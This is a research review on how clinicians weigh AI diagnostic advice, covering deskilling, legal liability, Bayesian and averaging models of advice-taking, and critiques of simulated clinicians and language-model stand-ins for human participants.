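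The detection rate on days with AI makes the workload explanation more plausible. It was 25.3%, lower than the 28.4% the same endoscopists achieved before they had AI, even though AI raises detection by about 8 points in randomised trials. Either the endoscopists' skill had declined by more than AI could offset, or something else, such as workload, was lowering detection on all days.

A Norwegian trial tested how endoscopists perform after they stop using AI. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The figures are the share of colonoscopies in which they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

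| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group was significantly worse after the AI than before it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish decline may fade once doctors stop using AI altogether, which would fit a habit better than a lost skill. But the results for the experienced group are also consistent with a fall of about 5 points, nearly as large as the Polish one. Those endoscopists also gained nothing from the AI while they had it, so they may never have relied on it.

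Doctors who learn with AI from the start may differ too. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report that trainees taught with AI later performed better colonoscopies, but the study included only six endoscopists.

### The legal cost of overruling the AI

Clinicians in experiments also don't face the threat of a lawsuit. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a study in which mock jurors considered radiologists who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. When the AI had flagged the problem, 72.9% of jurors sided with the patient in the brain bleed case and 78.7% in the lung cancer case. Jurors were more lenient when the AI had missed it too.

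If real juries behave like this, radiologists have a reason to defer to the AI whether it flags a clot or finds none. A radiologist who rejects a flag risks a worse outcome in court, and one who accepts a negative result has some protection if it proves wrong. Correctly rejecting a false alarm brings no similar legal benefit, because that patient has no reason to sue. At Northwell, about six out of seven rejected flags were false, but a radiologist who fears wrongly rejecting the seventh might report a possible clot, or order another test, in all seven cases.

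In a log, that would look like automation bias, even though the radiologist never believed the AI. Training radiologists to be more sceptical would do little to change it. Telling jurors how often the AI is wrong might do more, since fewer of them ruled against the radiologist when they were given the system's error rate. Goldsmith-Pinkham's group mention liability as one possible reason radiologists came to accept more flags, but they can't test this with their data.

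### Why laboratory and hospital figures differ

The Northwell AI was wrong in at least 635 of 32,501 scans, or about 2%, counting only errors that the specialists confirmed. The AI was wrong in 30% of cases in the mammography experiment and 47% in the eye-tracking experiment. Researchers add errors because, at a 2% error rate, a reader who assessed 60 cases would see about one piece of wrong advice, too few to measure its effect.

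Wrong advice can therefore mislead clinicians often in the laboratory and still do little overall harm in hospitals. The physicians who used CORA gave up 35% of their right answers when wrong advice contradicted them. If radiologists did the same with a system that was wrong on 2% of scans, they would lose at most seven right answers per thousand scans.

The laboratory and routine-care evidence on omission errors is harder to reconcile. In the eye-tracking study, readers using AI found only about half as many of the cancers it missed as they found without it. If the radiologists in Goldsmith-Pinkham's study had a similar drop in finding the clots their AI missed, the proportion of scans with a reported clot should have fallen by about 1.3 percentage points. It did not fall, although extra clots found with the AI's help could have hidden part of the drop. The effect was probably smaller in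 routine care than in the laboratory, but the records can't rule out a modest one.

More experienced clinicians tended to resist wrong advice better in experiments, but years in practice had no clear relationship with agreement with the AI in the clot records, which include both right and wrong flags.

Clinicians may also be more likely to believe an AI's error when its errors are rare. About 5% of the Northwell AI's positive results were confirmed false alarms, so a radiologist there might see nineteen correct flags for every false one.

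## Which models describe how clinicians weigh AI advice against their own judgement?

If an AI's alerts are right nineteen times for every time they are wrong, a radiologist who knows only that the AI flagged a scan should put the odds of a clot at 19 to 1. Radiologists also look at the scan themselves, so a model of how they use advice has to describe how they combine the alert with their own reading. It helps to start with how they should combine them.

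### Counting shared evidence once

The odds of a disease are the probability that the patient has it divided by the probability that they don't, so a probability of 30% means odds of 0.3 / 0.7, or 0.43. A likelihood ratio measures the strength of a piece of evidence: how many times more often it turns up in patients with the disease than in patients without it. Bayes' rule links them:

Odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

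Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

Log-odds after = log-odds before + log of the likelihood ratio

On the log-odds scale, evidence for the disease adds and evidence against it subtracts, which makes it easy to describe someone who gives a source too much or too little weight.

AI advice is hard to weigh because it is often based on the same evidence as the clinician's own judgement. Suppose a doctor reads an X-ray and puts the chance of pneumonia at 30%. An AI analyses the same X-ray and gives an output that is nine times as common in patients with pneumonia as in patients without it, which is a likelihood ratio of 9. But among patients whose X-rays look like this one to the doctor, that output is only three times as common in those with pneumonia as in those without it. The doctor should therefore use a likelihood ratio of 3 to update the 30% estimate.

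| What the doctor does | Calculation | Final probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Counts the shared evidence once | 0.43 × 3 = 1.29 | 56% |
| Ignores the overlap | 0.43 × 9 = 3.86 | 79% |
| Ignores the overlap and gives the AI half weight | 0.43 × √9 = 1.29 | 56% |

Halving a weight on the log-odds scale means taking the square root of the likelihood ratio. The doctor in the last row makes two mistakes that cancel out to give the right answer, so a researcher who sees only the 30% and the 56% can't detect them. The mistakes stop cancelling out if the next piece of advice rests on a blood test that the doctor hasn't seen. Its full ratio of 9 is then new information, and the same habits leave the doctor at 56% when the right answer is 79%.

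Overlap between the doctor's evidence and the AI's can matter a great deal when a disease is rare. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one patient in a thousand. The doctor and the AI each flag 70% of patients who have it and 1% of those who don't. One flag raises the probability of disease to 6.5%, but two flags based on separate evidence raise it to 83%. If the AI only repeated the doctor's reasoning, the second flag would leave the probability at 6.5%.

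Ignoring the overlap between what the doctor and the AI know can make even good advice harmful. In the model that Amin and colleagues use, each party forms an opinion by averaging many small clues. For example, a doctor might have 100 equally useful clues and no other information about the patient, while an AI has 50 clues, 40 of which the doctor already has. If the doctor counts each clue once, the final estimate rests on 110 clues. If the doctor treats the AI as a separate source, 40 clues are counted twice. The estimate is then only about as accurate as one based on 98 clues, slightly worse than the doctor's own, because the double counting loses more accuracy than the AI's ten new clues add.

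### What 227 radiologists did

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) fitted a log-odds model to the assessments of 227 professional radiologists. They read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 Stanford patients. For each possible abnormality, they gave a probability and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The researchers varied whether the radiologists saw predictions from CheXpert, an AI that reads only the X-ray, and whether they saw the patient's clinical history. Some radiologists read the same patients both with and without the AI.

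Most of these abnormalities have no definitive test, so the researchers used the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists as the correct answer. "Accuracy" here means agreement with that panel. The main results cover two broad groups of abnormalities, those of the lungs and those of the heart and central chest.

CheXpert alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved the radiologists' probability estimates about 18% closer to CheXpert's but did not make them more accurate on average. Clinical history, which CheXpert lacked, reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%. So the radiologists had useful information that CheXpert didn't, and a radiologist who combined it perfectly with CheXpert's predictions would have been more accurate than CheXpert alone.

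The average effect was small because gains in some cases roughly cancelled losses in others. The predictions helped when CheXpert gave a very low probability of an abnormality and did harm when the probability was intermediate. They also improved the performance of radiologists who had been unsure and worsened that of radiologists who had been confident that no abnormality was present.

To explain this pattern, the researchers used the equation

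Log-odds with AI = d × own log-odds + b × log of the AI's likelihood ratio

A rational radiologist would set both b and d to 1 and use the likelihood ratio that allows for overlap. In the best-fitting version, d was 0.88 and b was 0.26, and the radiologists used the AI's likelihood ratio as if it were independent of their own reading. They therefore made both mistakes from the pneumonia example, though the mistakes offset each other less closely. With these weights, the doctor who began at 30% would end at about 46%, below the correct 56%.

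#### How the researchers told the two errors apart

Giving the AI too little weight cannot by itself explain the harm. A radiologist whose only error is underweighting the AI adjusts their assessment in the right direction, but not far enough. If the adjustment is large enough to change a decision, a perfectly rational reader with the same information would have changed it too. The radiologist therefore gains less from the AI than they could, but is never worse off for having seen its advice.

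A clinician who ignores the overlap between the AI's evidence and their own can adjust their estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose 20% of patients have a lung abnormality and the AI gives one patient a 40% chance. Taken alone, the AI's figure raises the odds of an abnormality, with a likelihood ratio of about 2.7. But the radiologist has already seen a white patch and put the chance at 80%. When a patch like that is a true abnormality, the AI usually gives a much higher figure. Suppose it gives about 40% for one in ten of the true abnormalities and three in ten of the harmless lookalikes. Allowing for overlap, the likelihood ratio is then one-third, and the radiologist's estimate should fall from 80% to 57%. If they ignored the overlap, it would rise to 91%. Halving the AI's weight would still leave it at 87%, so in this case giving the AI too little weight can't cancel the error from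 ignoring overlap.

Agarwal's group estimated both ratios for every assessment, using the radiologists' unaided probabilities to work out what the AI added. The two ratios pointed in opposite directions in 22.5% of assessments, and in these the AI's predictions increased the average error by 4.2 percentage points. In another 25.1%, radiologists who ignored the overlap should have moved in the right direction and no further than they ought to, and the average error fell by 9.5 points. Underweighting alone seems unlikely to explain the increase in error in the first group.

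Two versions of the model in which radiologists did allow for overlap fitted much worse. They also gave different values for b, 0.25 and 0.53, so the estimated weight on AI advice depends on what the researcher assumes about overlap. The group had not preregistered this comparison of models. The weights are also averages across radiologists who differed a good deal, and 48% of them did improve with the AI.

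#### Why few cases should go to both

The researchers then worked out whether each X-ray should be read by the AI, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who can see the AI's prediction. They treated the AI as free and a radiologist as costing $10 per patient. For the lung abnormality, the AI should decide almost every case if a miss costs less than about $100. As that cost rises, radiologists should handle more cases, up to 51%, but read most of them without the AI.

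This is because assisted radiologists did worse than the AI alone in some cases and worse than unassisted radiologists in others. When CheXpert was confident that an abnormality was absent, radiologists improved by seeing its prediction but gave it too little weight, so the AI did better alone. When CheXpert was uncertain, seeing its prediction made radiologists worse, so they did better without it. If radiologists were perfectly rational, it would be worth showing them the prediction in every case they read.

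This result comes directly from the recorded performance, so it would stand even if the log-odds equation were wrong. A team's accuracy can sometimes be predicted without any model of behaviour. But the conclusion depends on the clinicians and the AI. In the knee-ligament experiment, clinicians using AI did better than either the clinicians or the AI alone, and the best rule hid the advice on only 16 of 200 scans. The radiologists' task was also narrower than writing a real report, and some radiologists might read differently if they knew they were getting only the cases that were hard for the AI.

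Amin and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from theory alone. In their model, if clinicians keep double-counting while the AI improves, the AI eventually does better alone than with a clinician. Teaching clinicians to allow for the overlap between the AI's information and their own would delay that point. CheXpert dates from 2019, and a stronger system would probably take over more of the cases in Agarwal's calculation.

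### Averaging, and deciding whether to listen at all

Log-odds models suit yes-or-no questions. For a quantity, such as the percentage of tumour cells in an image, a weighted average of the clinician's and the AI's estimates is more natural, and it can be just as rational if the two estimates are independent.

Rosbach and colleagues modelled the pathology experts' aided estimates as a weighted average of each expert's own earlier estimate and the AI's. Across all 560 aided estimates, the weights were 0.55 on the expert's estimate and 0.44 on the AI's. With the ten-second countdown, the weights were almost equal, at 0.50 and 0.48. They also cite a study in which general practitioners estimating cancer risk moved 54% of the way to the AI's figure on average.

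If people average advice with their own estimate using a fixed weight, they always move the same share of the distance to the advice, and don't move at all when it matches their estimate. Rosbach and colleagues found that pathologists gave more weight to advice close to their own estimate, so the weight they used may not be fixed, although the study's selection of cases could also explain this finding.

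A fitted average can also describe a group well without describing any of its members well. In *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022) propose that people first decide whether to use the advice (activation), then how much to change their answer (integration). More than 1,100 online participants judged, for example, the period of a painting or whether a comment was sarcastic, marking their answer on a sliding scale before and after advice. In the main experiments, participants moved the slider by more than the width of its knob in only 34% to 55% of cases.

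Thirty-seven dermatologists took the same test, judging from photographs whether to biopsy skin lesions. They changed their answers about 30% of the time, whether the advice was labelled "AI" or "human". They were less likely to change an answer if they were confident, had more years of practice, or received advice that agreed with them. When they did change an answer, experience had no detectable effect on the size of the change.

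The difference between the models matters most near a decision threshold. Suppose ten dermatologists each put the chance of cancer at 60% and would biopsy anything above 50%. The AI wrongly gives 30%. If all ten move three-tenths of the way toward the AI's figure, they end at 51% and still biopsy. If three adopt the AI's figure and seven ignore it, the average is also 51%, but three patients do not get a biopsy.

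Vodrahalli and colleagues' results don't quite support their claim that people who use advice make larger changes when it agrees with them. They counted a change as positive if the person became surer of their original answer and as negative if they became less sure. The coefficient for agreement therefore mostly reflects the direction in which advice moved people, and gives little indication of whether agreeing or contradicting advice moved them further.

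### People who are nearly certain move the most

Under the log-odds model, someone who thinks something is 2% likely needs very strong evidence to get near 50%, so ordinary advice should barely change extreme probabilities. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) found the reverse in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*.

In one study, 377 Americans looked at 160 photographs of faces and estimated the probability that each person was over 21. They then received an AI's advice, either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and could revise their answer. The AI was right 76% of the time. Participants were right 62% of the time before the advice and 66% after it. They did not change their answer at all in 78.6% of more than 60,000 cases.

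When the AI did contradict participants, the size of their change depended on how sure they had been. Those who had put the probability of "over 21" at 10% or less moved from 2.5% to 31.8% on average after the AI answered "over 21". Those who had leaned only slightly towards "under 21" moved by about 8 percentage points. Taken alone, the AI's answer had a likelihood ratio of about 2.75, so by Bayes' rule someone at 2.5% should have moved to about 7%, and someone at 45% to about 69%. Participants therefore reacted far too much when they were nearly certain and far too little when they were unsure, and no single weight on the advice can describe both.

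Part of this could be sensible, because people who are right only 62% of the time are overconfident if they are 97.5% sure, and a participant who realises this when the AI disagrees should become much less confident. But when Kovach and colleagues treated the most extreme answers as less extreme than reported, the log-odds model still fitted worse than its rivals.

One of those rival models is a form of averaging. Participants behaved roughly as if "over 21" meant a probability of 85%, and moved their own estimate 30% of the way towards it. Another model, called weighted inertial updating, assumes that people keep their estimate if they already agree with the recommendation and otherwise move part of the way to 50%. This fits the finding that advice had almost no effect when participants already agreed with it. On average, they stopped reacting to "over 21" once their own probability was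 above 62%.

The table shows how the models differ when the AI gives an 80% probability of a disease that half the patients have. All settings except the radiologists' estimated weights are illustrative.

| Model | First estimate 30% | First estimate 70% | First estimate 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Log-odds, full weight, no allowance for overlap | 63% | 90% | 97% |
| Log-odds with the radiologists' weights | 40% | 75% | 91% |
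| Averaging, 30% weight on the AI | 45% | 73% | 87% |
| Two-stage, full adoption by those who listen | 30% for most, 80% for the rest | Nearly always 70% | Nearly always 90% |
| Inertial, half weight | 40% | 70% | 90% |

In every model, advice that contradicts the clinician moves them towards the AI, so the models are hard to tell apart in an experiment that only uses contradicting advice. Advice that agrees with the clinician distinguishes the models better, especially when the clinician is more confident than the AI. For example, a clinician who is 90% confident and sees that the AI agrees with 80% confidence should become more confident under the first model and less confident under averaging.

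The models also differ on false confirmation, where the AI shares the clinician's mistake. Under the log-odds model the clinician becomes surer of the mistake, while under inertial updating both the mistake and the clinician's confidence stay the same. The pathology experts' confidence did rise in the round with the AI, from 3.30 to 3.64 on a five-point scale. But they were also seeing the images for a second time, and a person can become more confident in an estimate without changing it.

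It is too early to drop the log-odds model for clinicians. Kovach's participants were lay people who received a verbal label, whereas Agarwal's radiologists saw a probability. Agarwal's group also report that a more flexible model led to nearly the same decisions as theirs. The next step is to fit the averaging and inertial models to the radiologists' data.

### How advice can be underweighted and still mislead

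Radiologists gave CheXpert about a quarter of the weight it deserved on its own, while in other experiments wrong advice overturned a third to a half of clinicians' right answers. The same clinician can show both patterns. Suppose a clinician disagrees with an AI in 100 cases, and the AI is right in 80 of them. The clinician switches to the AI's answer half the time, whether or not it is right. They miss 40 corrections, so they rely on the AI too little. They also give up ten of the 20 answers they had right, so wrong advice misleads them 50% of the time.

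An overall weight on AI advice can't show how well clinicians tell good advice from bad. When physicians in the melanoma experiment disagreed with the AI, it was right 71% of the time, but they switched to its answer only 52% of the time. When their own answer was right and the AI contradicted it, they switched 44% of the time.

Even a small weight on the AI's advice can change a clinician's decision. If half of patients have a disease and the AI gives a 99% probability of it to a patient who doesn't, a clinician who initially estimated 40% and used the radiologists' weights would end at 70%. Confident errors can therefore mislead even clinicians who discount the AI heavily, especially those who were already unsure.

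The weights probably also differ between experiments. The mammography experiment built up radiologists' trust before showing them any errors, so there is no reason to expect a value of 0.26 to apply to those radiologists.

### Do people stop listening to an AI that keeps being wrong?

All these models keep the weight on advice fixed, but people should adjust it as they learn how good the adviser is. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether people do this in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*. Participants answered 30 tricky questions about science, logic and probability, each with two possible answers. They then discussed five of the questions with a language model that argued for an answer the researchers had assigned. The model argued for the right answer in all of the first four conversations with some participants, and in none with others. The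 researchers measured how often it persuaded people in the fifth conversation.

When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the model that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time and the one that had always been wrong 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so participants who had just heard four false arguments were no more sceptical than those who had heard four true ones.

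Trust also started high and fell with bad experience, but hardly rose with good experience. A simple learning rule has this property:

Estimated accuracy = (imagined successes + observed successes) / (imagined cases + observed cases)

A clinician who starts as if they had already seen the AI get eight out of ten cases right estimates its accuracy at 80%. Four successes raise that estimate to 86%, while four failures lower it to 57%. For a clinician who starts with little trust, successes would shift the estimate more than failures, so the effect of new cases depends on the starting estimate as well as the updating rule.

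In another of the experiments, language models persuaded participants 83% of the time and human advisers 65%, though the humans wrote their own arguments and may have argued less well. The models were also more persuasive in conversation than when participants saw only a line giving the model's answer.

Clinicians often lack prompt feedback too, and they may then judge an AI by how often it agrees with them. In the melanoma experiment, the AI was right in 80% of cases but agreed with the physicians' first diagnosis in 67%. Physicians who judged it by agreement would underrate it and give its advice too little weight. They would count all 359 of its potential corrections as errors, and all 150 of the mistakes it shared with them as successes. They would also give too much weight to an AI that made the same mistakes as they did.

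Telling people how accurate the AI is may not be enough to fix this. Kovach and colleagues told half of their participants how often the AI was right, overall and for each age group, and repeated the age-group rates with every recommendation. These participants revised their answers in much the same way as the others. Neither group's use of the advice changed noticeably over the 160 photographs, during which nobody learned whether the AI had been right.

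## What have simulated clinicians been built on so far?

The log-odds model of how clinicians weigh AI advice came from real assessments by 227 radiologists. Most programs proposed as simulated clinicians instead take their behaviour from rules their designers chose, from people doing a very different task, or from a language model told to act like a person.

Such behaviour is plausible if it looks like something a clinician might do, but to be validated it must match what real clinicians did when they faced the same kind of choice.

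### Psychologists who follow a rule

*SimClinician* (Cenacchi, Cao and Richards, 2025) describes a platform for testing how psychologists might respond to an AI system before any psychologist uses it. The AI rates the severity of a patient's depression from 0 to 4 and of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) from 0 to 2. The patients come from 276 clinical interviews in the E-DAIC collection. A simulated psychologist accepts the AI's ratings, raises or lowers both by one step, or defers the decision.

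The researchers varied the display (a number or a coloured band), the explanations (on or off), the time available (short or long) and whether overriding the AI took an extra click. They also gave the psychologists one of three policies, which leaned towards raising ratings ("safety"), lowering them ("parsimony") or seeking more information ("deferral"). They ran each of the 48 combinations 10,000 times, producing 480,000 simulated decisions. The main result is that the extra click, which the paper calls a confirmation step, raised acceptance of the AI's ratings by 22.9 percentage points.

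The published decision rule has five steps:

1. The program combines the AI's two ratings into a risk score from 0 to 100: Risk = 100 × (0.6 × depression / 4 + 0.4 × PTSD / 2).
2. It gives acceptance a score of 0.7 if the risk reaches the higher of two thresholds, 0.5 if it reaches only the lower one, and 0.2 if it reaches neither.
3. It gives overriding a score that depends on the policy. Raising the ratings gets this score only if the AI rated depression at 2 or 3, or PTSD at 1. Lowering them gets it only if the AI rated depression at 0 or 1 and PTSD at 0.
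4. It adds random noise to the scores, converts them into probabilities that sum to 100%, and draws an action at random.
5. If the draw is an override whose probability was below a "friction" threshold, the program records an acceptance instead.

The table applies the rule to three patients. The settings are illustrative: risk thresholds of 25 and 50, an override score of 0.2 in either direction, a friction threshold of 30%, and no noise.

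| AI's ratings | Risk | Score for accepting | Chance of an override | Accepted without the extra click | Accepted with it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Depression 1, PTSD 0 | 15 | 0.2 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Depression 2, PTSD 0 | 30 | 0.5 | 29% | 71% | 100% |
| Depression 3, PTSD 1 | 65 | 0.7 | 22% | 78% | 100% |

With these settings, the extra click raises average acceptance by 17 points. With a friction threshold of 25% the gain would be 7 points, and with 55% it would be 34. The gain is the total probability of the overrides that fall below the threshold. Because step 5 can only turn overrides into acceptances, the click could not have lowered acceptance in this simulation. The 22.9 points therefore follow from the rule and its settings, and are not a finding about psychologists.

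The click also has an unrealistically all-or-nothing effect for each patient. Requiring an extra click stops a simulated psychologist with a 29% chance of overriding from ever doing so, but doesn't deter one with a 50% chance at all. Cenacchi's group point to hospital record systems in which asking clinicians to justify an exception reduced inappropriate prescribing. This suggests that small obstacles can change behaviour, but doesn't show how much an extra click would change a psychologist's.

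The large number of runs doesn't show how close the simulation's output is to what psychologists would do. Each interview appears about 1,700 times, so the confidence intervals are narrow, but they reflect only how precisely the researchers measured the output of their own rule.

#### Why the rule cannot show either bias

The published rule uses only the AI's ratings and the policy settings, not the patient's voice, words and facial movements that the dashboard displays. The simulated psychologist never forms an initial judgement, so the program can't produce a negative consultation, where the clinician gives up a right answer, or a false confirmation, where the AI agrees with the clinician's earlier mistake. The paper links confirmation bias to the probability of "confirming", but in the rule this is only the probability of accepting the AI's ratings.

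The rule also doesn't use the patient's true condition. Suppose the AI gives two patients the same ratings, correctly for one and wrongly for the other. The simulated psychologist is equally likely to accept both, so anything that raises acceptance raises it for both right and wrong advice. If the AI were right about 80% of patients at every severity, 23 more acceptances per hundred patients would include about 18 right ratings and 5 wrong ones. If it were right about 40%, they would include about 9 right ones and 14 wrong ones. Whether the extra click would improve safety, as Cenacchi and colleagues say it does, therefore depends on the AI's accuracy.

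The simulated psychologists are particularly bad at catching illness that the AI has missed. If the AI rates a severely depressed patient at 0 or 1 and finds no PTSD, step 3 gives a score only to lowering the ratings, so the simulated psychologists raise them only through random noise. A team that used this rule to study omission errors would conclude that psychologists almost never correct them.

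The published rule has no score for deferral, yet the results include deferrals, so the program must contain something the formula leaves out. Cenacchi's group also report that 95% of decisions took less than about 139 milliseconds, and conclude that the extra click adds little time. People need longer than that just to react to a flash of light, so this figure measures the speed of the software.

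SimClinician is more convincing as a test of the software. A program can press the same buttons in the browser that a psychologist would, to find broken controls and slow screens before anyone takes part in a study.

The authors acknowledge that their simulated psychologists are simple. They warn against mistaking gains in simulation for clinical benefit, and want such results labelled as simulated. They propose running a small pilot with clinicians, adjusting the policy settings until the simulation matches the pilot's overrides and deferrals, and then repeating the analysis. They also suggest setting the override tendencies from hospital record system logs. Both ideas would give the rule more realistic numbers, but it would still not include an initial judgement, and hospital logs usually don't record one either.

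### Nurses fitted to speed-dating predictions

Tajima (2026), in *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing*, did fit a simulation to human data, but not to data from nurses. The data came from three experiments in which lay people, recruited online, used an AI to predict whether people at a speed-dating event would want to meet again. Tajima used the results to estimate how accurate an AI must be before nurses can safely use it. In simplified form, the model is:

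Reliance = 0.471 + 0.201 × AI accuracy + effects of experience and task complexity

Error rate = reliance × (1 − AI accuracy)

Tajima fitted only the two numbers shown, using nine averages from the speed-dating experiments. The effects of experience and complexity were chosen from theory and earlier research. For a novice nurse doing a complex task with an AI that is 90% accurate, the model gives a reliance of 94%. About 65 percentage points come from the fitted part and 29 from the assumed effects of experience and complexity.

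After 270,000 simulated decisions, Tajima concludes that the AI must be about 89% accurate to keep such a nurse's error rate below 10%. The simulation was hardly needed to show this, because nurses who accept nearly all advice and make no mistakes of their own will be wrong almost exactly as often as the AI is.

The assumption that nurses make no mistakes of their own matters more the less they rely on the AI. In the model, an experienced nurse doing a simple task with an AI that is right half the time relies on it in 42% of decisions, and so makes errors in 21%. If the nurse's own judgement were right only 70% of the time, the error rate would be 38%. Tajima recognises the problem and also analyses a version in which nurses can make their own mistakes.

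Another weakness of the speed-dating data is that "reliance" mostly means how often people's final answers matched the AI's. That includes people who would have given the same answer anyway, which is common when there are only two options. In one of the experiments, people agreed with the AI 64% of the time when its accuracy was 50% and 66% of the time when it was 80%. Agreement hardly changed, so it may be a poor measure of how people responded to the AI's accuracy.

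The fitted effect of accuracy is also doubtful. The three experiments give slopes of 0.02, 0.04 and 0.16 separately, but the combined slope is 0.20. Tajima describes this as a weighted combination of the three, but a weighted average can't be higher than the largest of them. The combined slope probably also reflects differences in overall agreement between the experiments, and those differences had little to do with accuracy.

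Tajima calls the accuracy thresholds illustrative and says the model needs testing with nurses. The study shows that fitting a simulation to human data is not enough if the people and the task differ too much from those the simulation is meant to represent.

### Language models as stand-ins

A researcher using a language model doesn't have to write a decision rule. The researcher describes the person the model should play, shows it a case and some advice, and records its answer. The model can respond to the wording of an explanation, which SimClinician's rule can't. Its answers also tend to sound like a person's, so it is easy to believe they match what people would do.

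Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, tested this belief against Rel-A.I., an earlier reliance experiment by Kaitlyn Zhou and colleagues. In the part of Rel-A.I. that they used, 50 people saw a question and only the opening words of an AI agent's answer, such as "I'm certain it's" or "I'm not sure it's", then chose whether to rely on the agent or look up the answer themselves. The questions covered college mathematics, abstract algebra, philosophy, world religion and law.

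Wang and Hu gave the same 90 questions to several language models. In their more controlled test, the model chose between A and B, one meaning "rely" and the other "look it up". The researchers recorded the probability the model gave each letter, then swapped the letters' meanings and averaged the results. The table shows how often people and two of the models relied on the agent, averaged over the five subjects.

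| How the agent's answer sounded | People | Mistral Small | Qwen 72B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Certain | 87% | 43% | 35% |
| Fairly certain | 54% | 33% | 22% |
| Unsure | 9% | 11% | 0% |

Like people, both models relied more on answers that sounded more certain. Their reliance rates across the 15 combinations of subject and certainty ranked in nearly the same order as people's (rank correlations of 0.84 and 0.87). But people relied on certain answers 77 percentage points more often than on unsure ones, while the gap for the models was only 32 to 35 points.

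Mistral Small came closest to the human rates in this test, missing them by 22.5 points on average. This was only slightly better than guessing the overall human average for every combination, which would have missed by 27.2 points. Qwen 72B did worse than that guess, missing by 30.9 points.

The models were even worse at predicting differences between academic subjects. When the agent sounded certain, people relied on it 90% of the time in college mathematics and 83% in law, whereas Qwen 72B relied on it 55% of the time in mathematics and 2% in law. Mistral Small was again the closest, but its errors on these differences averaged 8.3 points. Assuming that the subject makes no difference would have given an average error of only 4.6 points, and Wang and Hu estimate that repeating the experiment with another 50 people would give about 3.5.

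Small changes in the method also affected the results. Swapping the meanings of A and B changed the models' reliance rates by 4 to 8 points on average, and by up to 25 points in a single combination. In a separate test where models answered in words, Wang and Hu gave them short descriptions of the person to play, covering habits such as checking answers. The descriptions reduced Phi 3.5 mini's average error on reliance rates from 37.8 to 20.0 points, but raised its error on the differences between subjects from 10.3 to 17.2. A researcher who checked only the first error would conclude that the simulation had become more realistic.

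These results provide little direct evidence about doctors. The experiment had only 50 participants, all lay people answering quiz-like questions. The models were open, with at most 72 billion parameters, and much weaker than today's leading models. The experiment didn't record participants' initial judgements or measure whether they responded differently to right and wrong advice. Even a model that matched the experiment's results perfectly might be misled far more or less often than a clinician.

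### Showing a bias but exaggerating it

*Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (Pilli and Nallur, 2026) is more encouraging. It tested 1,648 people for the framing effect, in which people choose differently when the same options are described in different words, and status quo bias, in which people favour whichever option they are told is the current one. Each participant had a simple or a demanding conversation with a chatbot and then faced one of six classic choices. The researchers gave language models each participant's demographic details and conversation, and asked them to choose as that participant.

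There were 12 conditions, one for each choice after each kind of conversation. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, reproduced the presence or absence of a bias in nine of them. In the other three, it showed a bias that people did not. The table gives the size of each bias after the simple conversation as Cohen's h, a measure of the difference between two proportions. A value of 0.46 could mean that the share choosing an option rises from 50% to 72%, and a value of 2.78 could mean that it rises from 0% to 97%.

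| Choice | Bias in people | Bias in GPT-4.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risky plans described in different ways | 0.21 | 1.77 |
| Distance to a restaurant in miles or minutes | 0.29 | 0.65 |
| Travel with or without an environmental message | 0.23 | 2.22 |
| Dividing a budget, with or without a current division | 0.78 | 1.50 |
| Investing, with or without a current investment | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Choosing a college job, with or without a current job | 0.46 | 2.78 |

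GPT-4.1 exaggerated every bias, most of them greatly. This would be a serious fault in a simulated clinician, because a design team usually knows that wrong advice will mislead some doctors and wants to know how many fewer a new display would mislead. A simulation that exaggerates biases this much could make a display that prevents one error per hundred diagnoses appear to prevent ten.

Telling the models to be biased made them match people less well. When Pilli and Nallur instructed GPT-4.1 to act as a human who is highly susceptible to cognitive biases, it matched people in only seven of the 12 conditions, because it now showed biases in five where people had none. An instruction to play "a doctor prone to automation bias" could easily have the same effect, with the model producing the bias because the researcher had asked for it.

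The newer model, GPT-5, was no better, matching people in only four of the 12 conditions when given a minimal instruction. Greater model capability alone might therefore not improve Wang and Hu's results, although only a new test could show that.

The simulations seem to have drawn little on information about the individual participants. In one case, giving GPT-4.1 the earlier conversation raised the share of individual choices it predicted correctly from 47% to 63%. But accuracy hardly changed when the researchers replaced the participants' replies with random text, so the improvement apparently came from the form of the conversation rather than from what the participants had said. Removing the demographic details also made little difference to the biases.

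These problems also appear in many books and papers. Pilli and Nallur acknowledge that models may reproduce the biases because they have learned the published results. A newly designed screen for showing AI advice has no published results, so a model's success on classic problems is weak evidence that it can predict how doctors will respond to that screen.

### Matching people's judgements but not their decisions

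Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (August 2026) found in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* that language models can agree with people about a case and still decide it differently. They tested 19 versions of 12 models, running some both with and without extended reasoning. Each version played a participant in earlier studies about two patients who need the same kidney. Patient A has no history of unhealthy behaviour, while Patient B has, for example, drunk heavily or smoked.

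People and models gave almost the same average rating for how responsible Patient B was for the behaviour (4.42 and 4.43 out of 5). But 67.6% of people chose Patient A to get the kidney, while models with extended reasoning did so 9.4% of the time and the other models 24.7%. Most model versions nearly always left the choice to chance, and they rated a decision based on behaviour as more unfair than people did (5.6 against 3.9 on a seven-point scale).

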